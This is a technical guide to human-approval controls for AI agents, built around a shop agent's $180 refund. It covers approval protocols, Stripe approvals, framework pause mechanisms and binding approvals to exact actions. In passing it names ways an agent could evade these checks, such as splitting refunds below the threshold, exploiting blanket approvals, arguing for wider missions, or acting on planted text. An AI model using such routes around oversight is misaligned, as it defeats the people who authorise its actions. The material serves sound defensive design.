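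The authorization server picks the approver under its own policy, and the approver may not be the person the agent's original token represents. For example, an agent working for a support employee can trigger a request to the finance manager. The approver can also be an organizational workflow or policy software, so the approved token is not by itself evidence that a human looked at the refund. If the shop wants a human decision, it has to configure the authorization server to require one.

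Many agent programs show a confirmation box before a risky action. This can stop mistakes, but the payment service usually receives no evidence of the confirmation that it can check. Under the proposal, the agent answers the payment service's challenge with a token from an authorization server that the service trusts. The authorization server may grant less than the challenge described, but never more, and the payment service must refuse the token for any other operation. The proposal also recommends that the service accept the token only once when the operation is high-impact or when repeating it would have a further effect, such as a second refund.

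When the authorization server accepts a challenge, it returns a success code and a number for the pending request. The code means only that the server has started work on the request, but the client can easily mistake it for approval. A client that made this mistake would tell the agent to proceed, but the agent would have no new token, so the payment service would refuse again.

In this design, the payment service decides when to issue a challenge, which is awkward for a shop that uses an outside provider. The provider would have to implement the proposal, and it has the refund amount but not the shop's rule that refunds above $50 need a person's approval, unless it offers a setting for this. The shop could instead put its own server in front of the provider and have that server issue the challenges, as long as the agent has no other way to move the money.

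### A denial that allows a request

The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group starts from the policy check instead of the token. Its Authorization API standardizes how an enforcement point queries a decision point about whether a subject may perform an action on a resource in a given context. The answer is true or false, with no third option for "ask a person", as with Cedar in the previous section.

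McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, adds that outcome without changing the two answers. For the $180 refund, the shop's decision point might return this:

```
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval_7731",
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
      "template": "refund_over_50",
      "expires_at": "2026-10-07T09:50:00Z"
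    }
  }
}
```

The "access_request" object means that a person or process may be able to resolve the denial. The shop's policy never lets the agent issue a $620 refund, so the decision point would leave the object out for that request, and the denial would be final.

For the $180 refund, the shop's gate blocks the call and submits an access request that includes the evaluation number, so the receiving service can match the request to this denial. The service returns a task handle, an identifier the gate can use to check progress. The handle still works if the gate restarts or another instance takes over, so the approval can take days.

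When the manager approves, the gate sends the request to the decision point again with the approval attached, and releases the refund only if the decision point now returns true. In a blog post on the design, McGuinness describes the approval as an input that current policy may accept or reject. Suppose the manager approves at 11:00, but an employee already refunded the customer by phone at 10:30. A policy that checks the order's current balance will deny the agent's refund despite the approval.

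The denial has to remain a denial while the request is pending, mainly because nobody has given the agent authority for this refund at 9:40, and an approval that may arrive later doesn't change that. A denial also works with older gates, since a gate that doesn't recognize "access_request" will still read "decision: false" and block the refund. If the decision point returned true with a note that approval was pending, the same gate would issue the refund.

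McGuinness also wants to keep the approval software from becoming the real authority. In the blog post's example, an agent is refused, a colleague clicks approve in Slack, and an administrator then widens a list of permitted actions. The exception remains long after the task is over. The fresh evaluation adds one more policy decision per approval, which seems small next to the time a manager spends on the approval.

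Approval must also be able to resolve the denial. The $180 request lacks only authority, unlike the previous section's request, which lacked a destination that the agent could add itself. If the approval form requires something the gate doesn't have, such as a photograph of the lamps, then under the profile, the gate must not invent a value. It has to get the photograph from someone who has it or abandon the request.

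The profile's matching rules can miss a change in the refund amount. An approval always covers the subject, action and resource, but it covers context items only if the decision point has marked them as relevant to authorization. If the shop sends the refund amount as context and forgets to mark it, an approval for $180 would also match a later request for $400 on the same order. The policy could still refuse the larger refund by checking the order.

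The working group adopted the profile in May 2026, according to McGuinness, and the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced it as a working group draft on 15 June. The text is Draft 1 and may still change. It does not specify how approvers find pending requests or what they see, so two conforming products could show a manager very different screens.

McGuinness says CIBA solves a different problem from the profile, because CIBA collects a fresh login or consent and ends in a token, whereas the profile is for deciding whether the agent's authority should grow and ends in a new policy decision. The OpenID Foundation instead presents the profile as CIBA's counterpart for authorization and includes approval among the things CIBA standardized. McGuinness overstates the difference if CIBA carries the detailed entry for order 1001, because the manager then approves a particular refund. Even then, the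 profile requires a second policy evaluation between the manager's answer and the payment, and CIBA itself does not. A short interval still remains between that evaluation and the commit.

### AAuth and the person server

Both of these drafts build on systems that shops already run, but Dick Hardt, the editor of OAuth 2.0, has proposed a separate protocol for agents. In *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), each agent signs every request with its own key. Tokens work only with that key, so someone who copies a token from a log can't use it. Version 11, dated 25 September 2026, is an individual proposal that expires on 29 March 2027. McGuinness, in *Mission Architecture on AAuth*, calls it an early-stage proposal that may change materially.

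AAuth adds a person server, which represents the person or organization the agent works for, so the shop could have one. The person server tracks whom each agent acts for, requests consent and records what the agent did. The organization chooses its own person server, and other parties can't impose one.

In the three-party version, the agent asks the payment service for access and receives a signed resource token describing the access it needs. The agent takes this token to the shop's person server, which consults the manager if necessary and returns an auth token. The agent presents the auth token to the payment service, which then applies its own rules. In the four-party version, the payment service has an access server that evaluates its policy, and the person server gets the auth token from it. Either the shop's side or the payment service's side can refuse the request.

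By default, this exchange might not include the $180 amount. The July revision of Hardt's *AAuth Protocol* (2026) describes the requested access with scope strings, as OAuth does, and leaves richer formats to companion specifications. Its example auth token lasts an hour. With such a token, a manager who consented to "refunds:write" through a person server would approve an hour of refunds, unless a companion format or the payment service's own rules narrowed the permission.

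The person server can also judge requests against a mission, a written description of a task that the agent proposes and the person server and the person approve. Hardt's example is a trip to Japan for two adults with a budget of "around $5k". The shop's mission might be to settle this week's complaints about damaged lamps, refund customers for the broken items, and ask before doing anything unusual. The person server computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the mission's exact text, and the tokens for the mission include it. If someone later attaches those tokens to a different description, the hash won't match.

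Each time the agent asks for access, the person server compares the request with the mission and with a log of its earlier dealings with the agent. This gives the person server context that the payment service lacks, such as that the agent might already have asked for three refunds for the same customer, each with a different explanation. The July revision states that missions are meant for decisions that cannot be reduced to rules in advance, and that either a human or an AI may make those decisions.

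A mission is therefore a poor substitute for a capped grant. Code can check whether an amount exceeds $5,000, but deciding whether $5,400 is still "around $5k" takes judgment. The lists attached to a mission are also weak limits. A mission can name tools that the agent may use without asking each time, but Hardt notes that nothing in the protocol enforces the list. It can also name approved services, but these only record what the person agreed to at the start, and the agent may ask for others later.

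The agent can also report a change of plan. If the shop runs out of replacement lamps, the agent might send an update saying it will now offer refunds instead. The person server can accept the update itself or wait for the person to decide. Once it accepts, the mission's original text and hash stay the same and existing tokens remain valid, but the person server judges later requests by both the mission and the update. Because an update can broaden the work, a misled agent could argue for wider authority in its own words if the shop lets the person server accept updates automatically. A person should therefore review any update that affects payments.

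Hardt does let the approver question the agent. The agent can attach a justification to a request, and the manager can reply with a question such as "Which lamps were broken?" The agent then answers, changes its request or withdraws it. The July revision recommends a limit of five rounds. The exchange may expose a confused agent, but probably not one misled by a forged warehouse note. The person server has to treat the agent's answers as untrusted input.

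For actions that involve no outside service, such as running a local tool, the July revision has the agent ask the person server for permission. If the answer is "denied", the agent must not proceed. No other server can block the action, so the agent's own program has to enforce the refusal. A refund that goes through the payment service is better protected, because a separate party can reject the token.

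### Who asks, and who decides last

The table assumes that the payment service carries out each refund and, in the AuthZEN row, that the shop runs its own gate.

| Design | Who asks the person | Where the decision is stored | What the agent receives | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Authorization server, usually long before the refund | Authorization server's records and the token | Token for a scope, or for details if the request includes them | Payment service |
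| CIBA | Authorization server, on another device | Authorization server's records and the token | Token for a scope, or for details if the request includes them | Payment service |
| Step-up authentication | Authorization server, which asks only for a login | No approval to store; the token records the login | Token with a newer or stronger login | Payment service |
| Transaction challenge | Authorization server | Authorization server's records and the token | Short-lived token for one operation | Payment service, after comparing the token with its challenge |
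| AuthZEN approval profile | Access request service, or a workflow behind it | Approval record at that service | No new credential; the gate holds the task handle | Shop's decision point, in the fresh evaluation |
| AAuth | Person server | Person server, in the mission log if there is a mission | Auth token tied to the agent's key | Payment service, under its own policy |

The last column matters most when the components reach different decisions. In the AuthZEN row, the payment service may have no record of the shop's approval, so the shop's gate must hold the only credential that can issue refunds, as the proxy in the previous section did. With a transaction challenge, the agent can hold its "refunds:write" token because the payment service refuses the $180 refund until it receives a token for that specific refund.

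The two drafts can also work together. The payment service could issue the challenge, and the authorization server could use the AuthZEN profile to get the approval and evaluate policy again before it issues the token. The profile allows systems that connect it to a token format to reuse the evaluation number as the transaction identifier. One number would then link the original denial, the manager's approval and the token that the agent presents for order 1001.

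For now, the shop can rely only on the finished standards and on what its payment provider supports. Its most practical choice is to run its own gate that follows the AuthZEN sequence. The gate denies the $180 refund, requests the manager's approval, and evaluates the policy again before sending the request to the provider. This needs no new provider feature, and the shop can switch to the standard messages if the draft becomes final.

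## How does a task wait while a person decides?

The shop's gate holds the $180 refund at 9:40 and sends the request to a manager, who may answer in a minute or be away until Monday. In the meantime, the agent's program may restart, and the customer may write again. If the refund is recorded only in the conversation, the model could lose track of it or propose it again. The shop therefore needs to store each held refund in a database, with a state that determines what can happen to it next.

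### The states of a held refund

| State | Order 1001 | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has requested $180, and the policy check is running | Pending, if the policy requires a person |
| Pending | The manager has not answered | Approved, denied, expired, canceled |
| Approved | The manager has agreed, but no money has moved | Executed, failed, canceled |
| Denied | The manager said no | None |
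| Expired | Nobody answered before the deadline | None |
| Canceled | The shop withdrew the request because the customer accepted new lamps | None |
| Executed | The payment service issued the refund | None |
| Failed | The payment service did not issue the refund | None |

A request can leave the pending state only once, but two managers may click "approve" and "deny" at the same moment, or one may click "approve" a second after the deadline. A conditional update in the database can resolve these conflicts by changing the state to approved only if the request is still pending. The first change takes effect, and any later one does nothing.

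Approved and executed have to be separate states because the manager's approval doesn't move any money. If the payment service were down at 11:00 and the shop's software used one state for both, it would show the refund as done, the agent would tell the customer the money was on its way, and nobody would look for the failure.

nullplatform's *Approval request lifecycle*, from a platform for software developers, goes further and keeps two fields, one for the decision and one for the execution. A request can then be approved and failed at once. The execution field also has a value for an action that is still running. That is useful when the connection drops just after the shop sends the refund, because the shop doesn't yet know whether the money moved and shouldn't record a failure until it has checked.

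### Stripe's two-party approvals

Stripe builds most of these states into its payment service. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains how an administrator can write a rule that pauses a sensitive action until a designated reviewer approves it. The guide's sample request uses a preview version of Stripe's interface, so details may change.

Each rule covers one kind of action, such as creating a refund or changing a bank account. The administrator can add conditions on the amount, the actor (a team member or an agent) and the rate of requests, and join them with "and" or "or". With the rule "above $50, or more than 20 refunds in an hour", Stripe would hold the $180 refund and the last 20 of the forty $45 refunds described earlier. But the rate condition counts requests, not dollars, so 20 refunds of $49 would still go through.

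The administrator also chooses whether the rule requires approval or blocks the action. The shop's policy needs both, but Stripe allows only one active rule per action, so the shop apparently can't add a second rule for refunds above $500. It could refuse those refunds in its own gate.

Stripe recognizes an agent by its API key, the credential a program presents with each request. According to Stripe's *API keys*, an administrator who creates a restricted key can tag it as an agent's. The tag doesn't change the key's permissions but makes it subject to approval rules. When an administrator creates the first such key, Stripe adds default rules for six actions: refunds, subscription cancellations, outbound payments, outbound transfers, payouts and currency conversions. The shop can edit or delete these rules, for example to add the $50 condition to the refund rule. The keys page also mentions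 account configuration changes, but the default rules don't cover them, so the shop should write its own rule for changes to its bank account. The default rules also don't cover an agent that uses one of the shop's ordinary keys.

At 9:40 the agent requests a $180 refund on order 1001. Stripe returns the error "approval_required" and creates an approval request. The shop's software has to recognize this error. If it treats the call as a failed payment and repeats it, the reviewer may find two requests for the same refund. The software can then attach a justification, such as "three of four lamps broken, photos in the support ticket", though this is still the agent's claim and not independent evidence.

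The reviewer approves or denies the request on Stripe's website or in its phone app. The administrator can assign individual reviewers or everyone with a certain role, but Stripe emails only reviewers who are assigned individually. If the shop assigns its whole support team by role, the refund may go unnoticed until someone opens the list of requests.

No one can approve their own request, but Stripe treats an agent's key and the administrator as separate actors, so even an account with one team member can use approvals. The owner of a one-person shop can tell the agent to refund $180 and then approve the refund herself. Her review can catch the agent's mistakes, but no one else checks her decision. A larger shop may have the same problem if the employee who directs the agent is also a reviewer.

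When the reviewer approves, Stripe completes the refund automatically. It sends the shop's software an event at each step:

| Event | When Stripe sends it | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| created | Stripe has opened the approval request | Tell the customer that the refund is under review |
| approved | A reviewer has approved | Keep waiting |
| rejected | A reviewer has denied | Tell the agent and look for another solution |
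| canceled | Someone has withdrawn the request | Close the case or record what replaced the refund |
| expired | Fourteen days have passed without approval | Have an employee contact the customer |
| succeeded | The refund has gone through | Tell the customer that the shop has paid |
| failed | Stripe could not complete the approved refund | Have an employee find out why |

A careless developer could easily confuse "approved" with "succeeded", especially because the two events will usually arrive close together.

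### Who sends the refund after approval?

With Stripe's approvals, the agent's part in the payment ends at 9:40. Stripe stores the request and runs it later, even if the agent's program has crashed. OpenTrain, a marketplace where companies hire people to train AI, also runs the stored action itself, but it sends the agent a success code, an approval link and an expiry time instead of an error. In the drafts in the previous section, the agent or the shop's gate resends the refund request after approval.

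If the service runs the stored request, the developer has to trust the service to keep that request unchanged, show the same request to the reviewer, and run it only once. The agent sends nothing after the approval, so the developer doesn't have to trust it not to change the amount.

The drawback is that the facts may be out of date by then. Suppose a manager approves the refund on the thirteenth day, but an employee has already refunded $60 for one of the three broken lamps. The stored $180 refund brings the total to $240, though the customer was owed only $180. A check against the order's balance would still pass, because the customer paid $240 for the order. To prevent this, the shop's software would have to cancel the pending request whenever an employee settles the complaint another way.

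If the agent resumes and sends the refund itself, its software can look up the order again first. But the developer then has to trust the resumed program to send what the manager approved, or add a gate that checks the refund against the approval before it goes out. If the program never resumes, the customer doesn't get the approved refund.

Stripe may have stopped requiring the requester to run an approved action. Its release notes for a private preview in April 2026 list "submit" and "execute" among the methods for an approval request, which suggests that the requester had to run the action after approval. The notes for the August preview list neither method and don't give a reason. The change makes sense for refunds, because the agent is the component most likely to be misled by planted text. A shop that wants to check the order one last time can do so in its own code.

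### Saving the task and resuming it

Even if Stripe holds the refund, the agent's conversation with the customer has to pause and resume later. A program that waits in memory loses its place when the server restarts, so agent frameworks save the task to storage.

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, organizes an agent's work into steps called nodes. A developer calls interrupt() where the agent should pause. LangGraph then saves the task under a thread ID and waits indefinitely. When the manager answers, the shop's software calls the agent again with the same thread ID and the answer. The answer might be true, false or an edited version of the request.

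The node then restarts from its beginning, not from the line where it stopped. If it emails the customer before it calls interrupt(), the customer gets the same email again at 11:00. If it issues a refund before that call, the shop may refund the customer twice. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the interrupt or in a separate node, and to recheck facts such as prices and stock after a long wait.

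LangChain also covers approvals that take place in an outside system, such as Stripe. The agent should save the outside request's identifier before it pauses. When it gets the signal to resume, it should check the request's status in the outside system rather than assume the request was approved, because a support employee might click "continue" while it is still pending.

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the guide for the company's Agents SDK (a library for building agents), attaches the pause to a tool. For the refund, the definition might look like this:

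```
const refund = tool({
  name: 'refund',
  description: 'Refund part or all of an order',
  parameters: z.object({ orderId: z.number(), amount: z.number() }),
  needsApproval: async (_context, { amount }) => amount > 50,
  execute: async ({ orderId, amount }) => { /* issue the refund */ },
});
```

When the model requests $180, the SDK doesn't run the tool. It pauses at the end of the turn and returns a list of the calls that need a decision. The shop can save the paused task as text in a database and load it again after the manager has approved or rejected each call.

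The saved task needs protection. It includes the approvals given so far, so anyone who can edit it might be able to add one. It also includes the application's context, where OpenAI warns developers not to leave secrets. If the shop updates its agent while the refund is pending, the new code may not fit the old task. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the task and keeping the older version of the SDK available.

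The SDK also has an "alwaysApprove" option, which approves a tool for the rest of the run with no cap on the amount. If the manager used it for the $180 refund, a later request for $1,800 in the same run would go through without review.

According to Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a question to the user through the Model Context Protocol is expected to take minutes, while a workflow, Cloudflare's tool for durable tasks, can wait for months or years without keeping the agent running. The workflow calls waitForApproval() and continues when another part of the software approves or rejects it.

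In Cloudflare's sample code, the calling program supplies the approver's name as an argument, so a shop that copied this code would record whatever name the caller sent. The shop should instead take the name from the manager's login and check that this person is allowed to approve refunds. LangGraph's resume value has the same problem, because "true" doesn't prove who sent it.

### A question in the middle of a tool call

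The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agent programs, called clients, to tools that run on servers. If the shop put its refund tool on an MCP server, the server could use a feature called elicitation to ask the user to confirm the refund before paying it.

Until July 2026, the server asked the user over a connection that stayed open while the user decided. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server now answers the refund call with "input_required" and a question, and the call ends. The client asks the user and repeats the call with the answer attached. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the database company Supabase welcomed the change because its servers keep no sessions. Supabase plans to ask users before its tools run a query that would delete data.

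The server can store its notes on the refund in a string called requestState, which the client holds during the wait and returns with the second call. Because the client could alter the string, the server has to treat it as untrusted input and, if it affects authorization, check that it hasn't been changed. The specification recommends including the requester's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the string. None of these prevents a client from using the same string twice, so a server that pays refunds has to enforce single use itself.

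Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three answers to a server's question. "Accept" means the user agreed, "decline" means the user refused, and "cancel" means the user closed the question without choosing. After a decline, the server might offer an alternative, and after a cancel, it might ask again later.

The meaning of "accept" depends on the mode of the server's request. In form mode, the client shows a form and returns the user's answers. In URL mode, the client asks the user for permission to open a web page, and "accept" means only that the user agreed to open it. If the shop's refund server issued a refund on receiving that "accept", it would pay before anyone had read the page.

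Elicitation is also a weak form of approval for this shop. In form mode the answer passes through the client, so the server can't verify whether a person clicked "accept" or the client filled it in. More importantly, the request goes to the client's user, who in a support chat may be the customer and would approve their own refund. Elicitation suits people confirming what their own agent is about to do, but the shop needs a separate approval request for a manager's decision.

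### Deadlines, denials and the time in between

If nobody answers, the refund must not go through. A shop that treated silence as approval would pay any refund requested while no approver was working, so an attacker could submit requests on a holiday.

Stripe's fourteen-day limit is a long wait for a customer with three broken lamps. The shop can set a shorter deadline and cancel the request when it passes, using a method in the August preview. Cloudflare's examples send a reminder after four hours, escalate after a day and time out after seven days. Escalation should bring in another approver, but it should not approve anything. In one example, the error message reads "escalating to manager" but the code only stops the workflow, so a developer who copied it would still have to write the step that contacts the manager. LangGraph sets no deadline, so the shop must run its own timer.

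A denial is more useful with a reason. OpenAI's SDK lets the approver's software send the model a message with the rejection, such as "The photos show two broken lamps, not three." The agent can then propose $120 as a new request, which needs its own approval. Without a reason, it might propose $180 again or try to settle the complaint with store credit. But anything sent to the model may end up in its reply to the customer, so a manager who suspects fraud should note that in the shop's records and send the model only a neutral refusal.

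While the refund is pending, the agent can help other customers and tell this one that the refund is under review. In OpenAI's SDK, calls that already have a decision can continue while others wait. The agent shouldn't settle the same complaint twice, such as by sending new lamps, or get around the wait by requesting four refunds of $45. To prevent both, the shop's policy check should hold any further refund or replacement on order 1001 while a request for that order is open.

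### The record of a decision

Months later, an accountant or a lawyer may ask why the shop paid $180 on order 1001. To answer, the shop needs a record that contains:

- the request's identifier, the time of the request, the agent and its key, and the person the agent was working for;
- the exact action, with the order, amount, currency and destination;
- the rule that required approval, and its version;
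- the information the approver saw, with the agent's own claims marked as such;
- the approver's identity, and how the system verified it;
- the decision, its time and the reason for it;
- the deadline, and any reminder, escalation or cancellation;
- the result of the execution, with its time and the payment service's refund number or error.

Stripe supplies part of this. Its security history logs when requests are created, approved or denied, and Stripe sends an event when an approved refund succeeds or fails. The shop should store that event with the rest. It also needs the history's record of changes to the approval rules. If someone raised the threshold from $50 to $5,000 for one afternoon, that afternoon's large refunds would have no approval requests, and only the log of rule changes would explain why. The agent should have no permission to edit either log.

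## What exactly does an approval cover, and when does it lapse?

At 9:45 a manager approves the agent's request to refund $180 on order 1001. The shop might record only her name, the agent's session number and the word "approved". Software can't later determine from that record which refunds she approved or how long her approval lasts.

### From a session to one exact refund

An approval can cover everything the agent does in a session, every use of one tool, a class of actions, or a single action with all its details. The table shows what the agent could do under each, ignoring any limits the payment service itself applies.

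| The approval covers | $180 on order 1001 | A further $60 on order 1001 | $400 on order 1003 | A new bank account for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's session | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent has a tool for it |
| The refund tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refunds of up to $200 each | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| $180 on order 1001, once | Yes | No | No | No |

The manager saw a request for $180 on order 1001, so only the last row matches what she agreed to. The third row may be sensible if she chooses it on purpose, but that would be a capped grant, which the next section covers.

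As with step-up authentication, proving who approved an action doesn't limit what the approval covers. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, the behavioral scientist Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves a machinery purchase with a biometric check. Two minutes later, a revised spreadsheet raises the quantity and changes the shipping destination. Tsipursky would void the approval after any material change to the supplier, destination, total or payment instructions. Deciding what counts as material takes judgment, so a gate in code needs a stricter test.

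### Binding an approval to one refund

The shop's gate can test for an exact match. It starts by collecting every detail that determines where the money goes:

```
{
  "action": "refund.create",
  "order": "1001",
  "amountCents": 18000,
  "currency": "USD",
  "destination": "card_3f7",
  "account": "shop-main"
}
```

Another program might write the same object with the fields in a different order or with fewer spaces. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, RFC 8785, prevents such differences by sorting the fields, removing the spaces and prescribing how to write numbers. The refund becomes one line:

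```
{"account":"shop-main","action":"refund.create","amountCents":18000,"currency":"USD","destination":"card_3f7","order":"1001"}
```

The gate then computes the line's SHA-256 digest, a 64-character fingerprint. The same line always gives the same digest, and changing 18000 to 24000 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest, so the digest can represent the whole refund.

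The canonical form removes only differences in layout. If the shop stored amounts as text, "180.00" and "180.0" would produce different digests, and the gate might block a correct refund. Storing amounts as whole cents avoids this. It is a more serious problem if the object doesn't fully specify the refund. If the destination were "original card" instead of a card's identifier, the digest would still match after someone changed which card the order record lists as the original.

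Next, the manager's device or the shop's approval service signs a second object that contains the digest:

```
{
  "actionDigest": "(the 64 characters)",
  "approver": "manager-4",
  "policy": "refund-policy-v12",
  "audience": "refund-gate",
  "nonce": "(a random value)",
  "expiresAt": "2026-10-07T10:00:00Z"
}
```

Each approval has a unique nonce, so the gate can tell apart two approvals of identical refunds. The audience is the only service that may accept the approval. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, specifies similar contents and has the approver hold the signing key, so the shop's server can't produce an approval by itself. If the approval service signs instead, managers have no keys to look after, but anyone who takes over that service can approve any refund.

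At execution, the gate recomputes the digest from the request it is about to send. It must not take the digest, or a description of the refund, from the agent. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), the IETF's copy of an earlier version, applies the same precaution when someone requests an approval, by rejecting the request if the supplied digest differs from one computed locally.

After checking the signature, the gate can follow the pseudocode in UT Austin's slides and test whether the approval is still within its lifetime (15 minutes in the slides), the digests match, and the nonce is unused. The gate has to test the nonce and mark it as used in one database operation. Otherwise, two copies of the agent's program could each find the nonce unused and send the refund.

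*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that turns an approval into a right to execute once. It checks expiry and the state of the records, then claims the right before the first irreversible step. A retry or a competing worker can't use the right again, and presenting the same approval again doesn't create another. If the shop claimed the right after paying, a crash between the two steps could lead to a second payment. Claiming it first avoids this, but a crash may still leave the customer without a refund and the shop with a used approval. Someone then has to find out whether the money moved, which the section on total limits discusses.

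The signature proves that the approval for this refund was signed with the manager's key or the approval service's. By 9:48, the manager may have withdrawn the approval or the shop may have used it, and the signature wouldn't show either, so the gate has to check for both when it pays.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

European payment law already requires a similar binding for people who pay online. The European Banking Authority (EBA) quotes the second Payment Services Directive, which requires authentication that "dynamically" links a remote payment to a specific amount and a specific payee. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the technical standards under that directive, turns this into four duties:

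- the payer is aware of the amount and the payee;
- the authentication code is specific to both;
- the code that the payment provider accepts corresponds to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to;
- any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen against alteration. A code specific to $1,800 does not protect the payer if the screen showed $180.

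The shop should bind each code to more than the amount and the customer, because a code for $180 to one customer would fit a refund on that customer's order 1001 or order 1002 equally well. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees. For the 3,000 late-delivery credits, this would fix the $15,000 total and the list of customers, but the wording doesn't require the code to fix each customer's share.

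The article also doesn't specify how to identify the payee. The EBA mentions the IBAN, an international bank account number, as one possibility. A shop should likewise bind the approval to the card or account identifier, not just the customer's name, which several people may share.

### Microsoft's action-bound approvals

Microsoft built this kind of binding into its Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of components for controlling agents. The design is in architecture decision record (ADR) 0030, which sets out the technical decision with its context and consequences. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that Microsoft accepted ADR 0030 on 13 September 2026. In Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, "accepted" means that the decision has an implementation.

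The toolkit computes a digest over the whole action. It checks and consumes the approval in one atomic operation, so no other change can occur between the two steps. The protocol also fails closed, refusing the action if a check can't succeed.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports running the toolkit's implementation and finding that it refused an action if the arguments had changed after approval. Adding a field also changed the digest, and each approval worked only once. Where the policy required a human, the toolkit did not accept a language model's output instead. The researchers rated it the strongest of the outside designs they tested alongside their own.

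They also found two limitations. The toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's format instead of the RFC 8785 format, and for three of their five sample numbers, a checker written in another language would compute a different digest. The mismatch causes a refusal, not a wrong payment, and a shop can avoid it by storing amounts in whole cents. ADR 0030 doesn't specify a limit on the number of pending requests. The module opened 50 without refusing any, so the shop's own software would have to keep managers from receiving too many.

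Under ADR 0030, the toolkit rejects a revoked approval, even if an earlier check succeeded, and it rejects an approval for a different action. Santos-Grueiro's comparison of approval designs identifies a gap that matters more for order 1001, which is that the application has to check any facts outside the binding. If the order changes but the refund stays the same, the toolkit alone won't detect the change.

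### A refund approved on old facts

An employee's $60 refund on the same order, as in the previous section's example, can cause this within minutes of the approval.

| Time | Event | Refunded so far | Still refundable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | The agent requests $180 for three broken lamps | $0 | $240 |
| 9:45 | The manager approves | $0 | $240 |
| 9:47 | An employee on the phone refunds $60 for one of the three lamps | $60 | $180 |
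| 9:48 | The gate checks the agent's approved refund | $60 | $180 |

At 9:48 the signature is valid, the digests match, the nonce is unused and the approval has twelve minutes left. The balance rule and the payment service would also accept the refund, because exactly $180 remains. The customer would then get $60 too much.

The manager's decision that the customer was owed $180 depended on nobody having refunded anything yet. A shorter expiry would leave less time for that to change, but here it changed two minutes after the approval.

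The shop can store the facts behind an approval alongside it and check them again just before payment. In UT Austin's example, an agent publishes a quiz for a student. The approver has seen a particular file and recipient, and the quiz is recorded as unpublished with no attempts. The software checks each of these facts again before it publishes the quiz. For order 1001, the stored facts might be "refunded: $0" and "no replacement sent". At 9:48 the refunded amount is no longer $0, so the gate refuses the payment. The agent can propose refunding the $120 still owed to the customer, but the shop should not reuse the old approval, because the manager never saw that refund or the facts behind it.

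The shop could instead store a version number that increases with every change to the order. This also catches changes that nobody thought to list, such as a note that the customer has returned a lamp. But a corrected phone number would void the approval too. Santos-Grueiro tested this trade-off in nine cases with harmless changes. All nine actions went through when the checks used only facts relevant to the action, and none did when the checks used counters for the whole service.

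The gate needs a separate lookup to tell whether an approval has been revoked. Suppose the manager looks at the photographs again at 9:46, sees only two broken lamps and withdraws her approval. The order record hasn't changed, so neither a version number nor the stored facts would show the withdrawal. The gate has to check both the order and the approval service, and either could change while it checks the other.

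### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule for this problem. Commit is the moment when the effect becomes durable. Under commit-time authorization, at least one complete and current justification must cover the exact effect at that moment. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Test at commit | Order 1001 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live permission covers this exact effect | The manager hasn't withdrawn her approval of $180 |
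| Premise | The facts behind the permission still hold | The shop has refunded nothing on the order |
| Dependency | Required earlier steps are complete | The warehouse has confirmed the damage |
| Binding | The request equals the permitted effect | The digests match |
| Eligibility | The task may still proceed | Nobody has closed or replaced the support case |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. It also requires the other three when the decision depends on them, and specifies who may supply each piece of evidence. For example, the approval service can attest that the approval is still in effect, but the agent can't.

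All the evidence that a refund is authorized has to come from the same approval. Suppose manager A approves the $180 refund when the order is at version 7, and the employee's $60 refund then brings the order to version 8. The shop asks manager B, who approves $180 at version 8 by mistake and withdraws the approval a minute later. The shop can't justify the refund by combining the version match from B's withdrawn approval with the fact that nobody has withdrawn A's.

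| | Approval still live? | Order version still current? |
|---|---|---|
| Manager A's approval | Yes | No, it names version 7 |
| Manager B's approval | No | Yes, it names version 8 |

A gate that tests each column separately pays the refund, because one row has a live approval and the other has a current version. Every piece of evidence is genuine, but neither manager has a live approval of this refund for the current version of the order. Santos-Grueiro calls this mistake evidence pooling. The correct rule is ∃J ∀s: a single justification J must pass every required test s. The faulty gate checks ∀s ∃J, so a different justification can pass each test.

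The rule doesn't require every approval to be current. If a manager newly approves $180 at version 8 and doesn't revoke that approval, the refund can proceed even though A's approval is out of date. Each piece of evidence identifies the approval its owner issued it for, and the gate rejects evidence issued for different approvals.

Santos-Grueiro's program CommitGate collects signed evidence from the owners and looks for a complete justification. The agent may pass along approval identifiers but can't create or change the evidence. A positive result is provisional because the manager could withdraw her approval a moment later. The service that makes the change therefore has to recheck the authority in the same atomic operation as the change. If that service owns both the approvals and the orders, it can lock the records while it checks and writes.

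### When approvals and orders have different owners

A lock on the order can't stop the manager from withdrawing an approval in another company's system. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation, which reserves authority for one action, not money from a budget. In the refund case, the approval service would check that the approval is valid and issue a reservation for this refund only, containing the order version, the policy version, an expiry and a nonce. The payment service would check and consume the reservation in the same operation as the refund.

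The drawback is that a reservation stays valid for a short time after the manager withdraws the approval behind it. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each server's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the payment service could still accept it up to τ + 2ε seconds after issue. With a ten-second reservation and clocks within half a second, this is 11 seconds. A shop that needs withdrawals to take effect immediately would have to let the approval service cancel reservations too, or have both services coordinate every payment.

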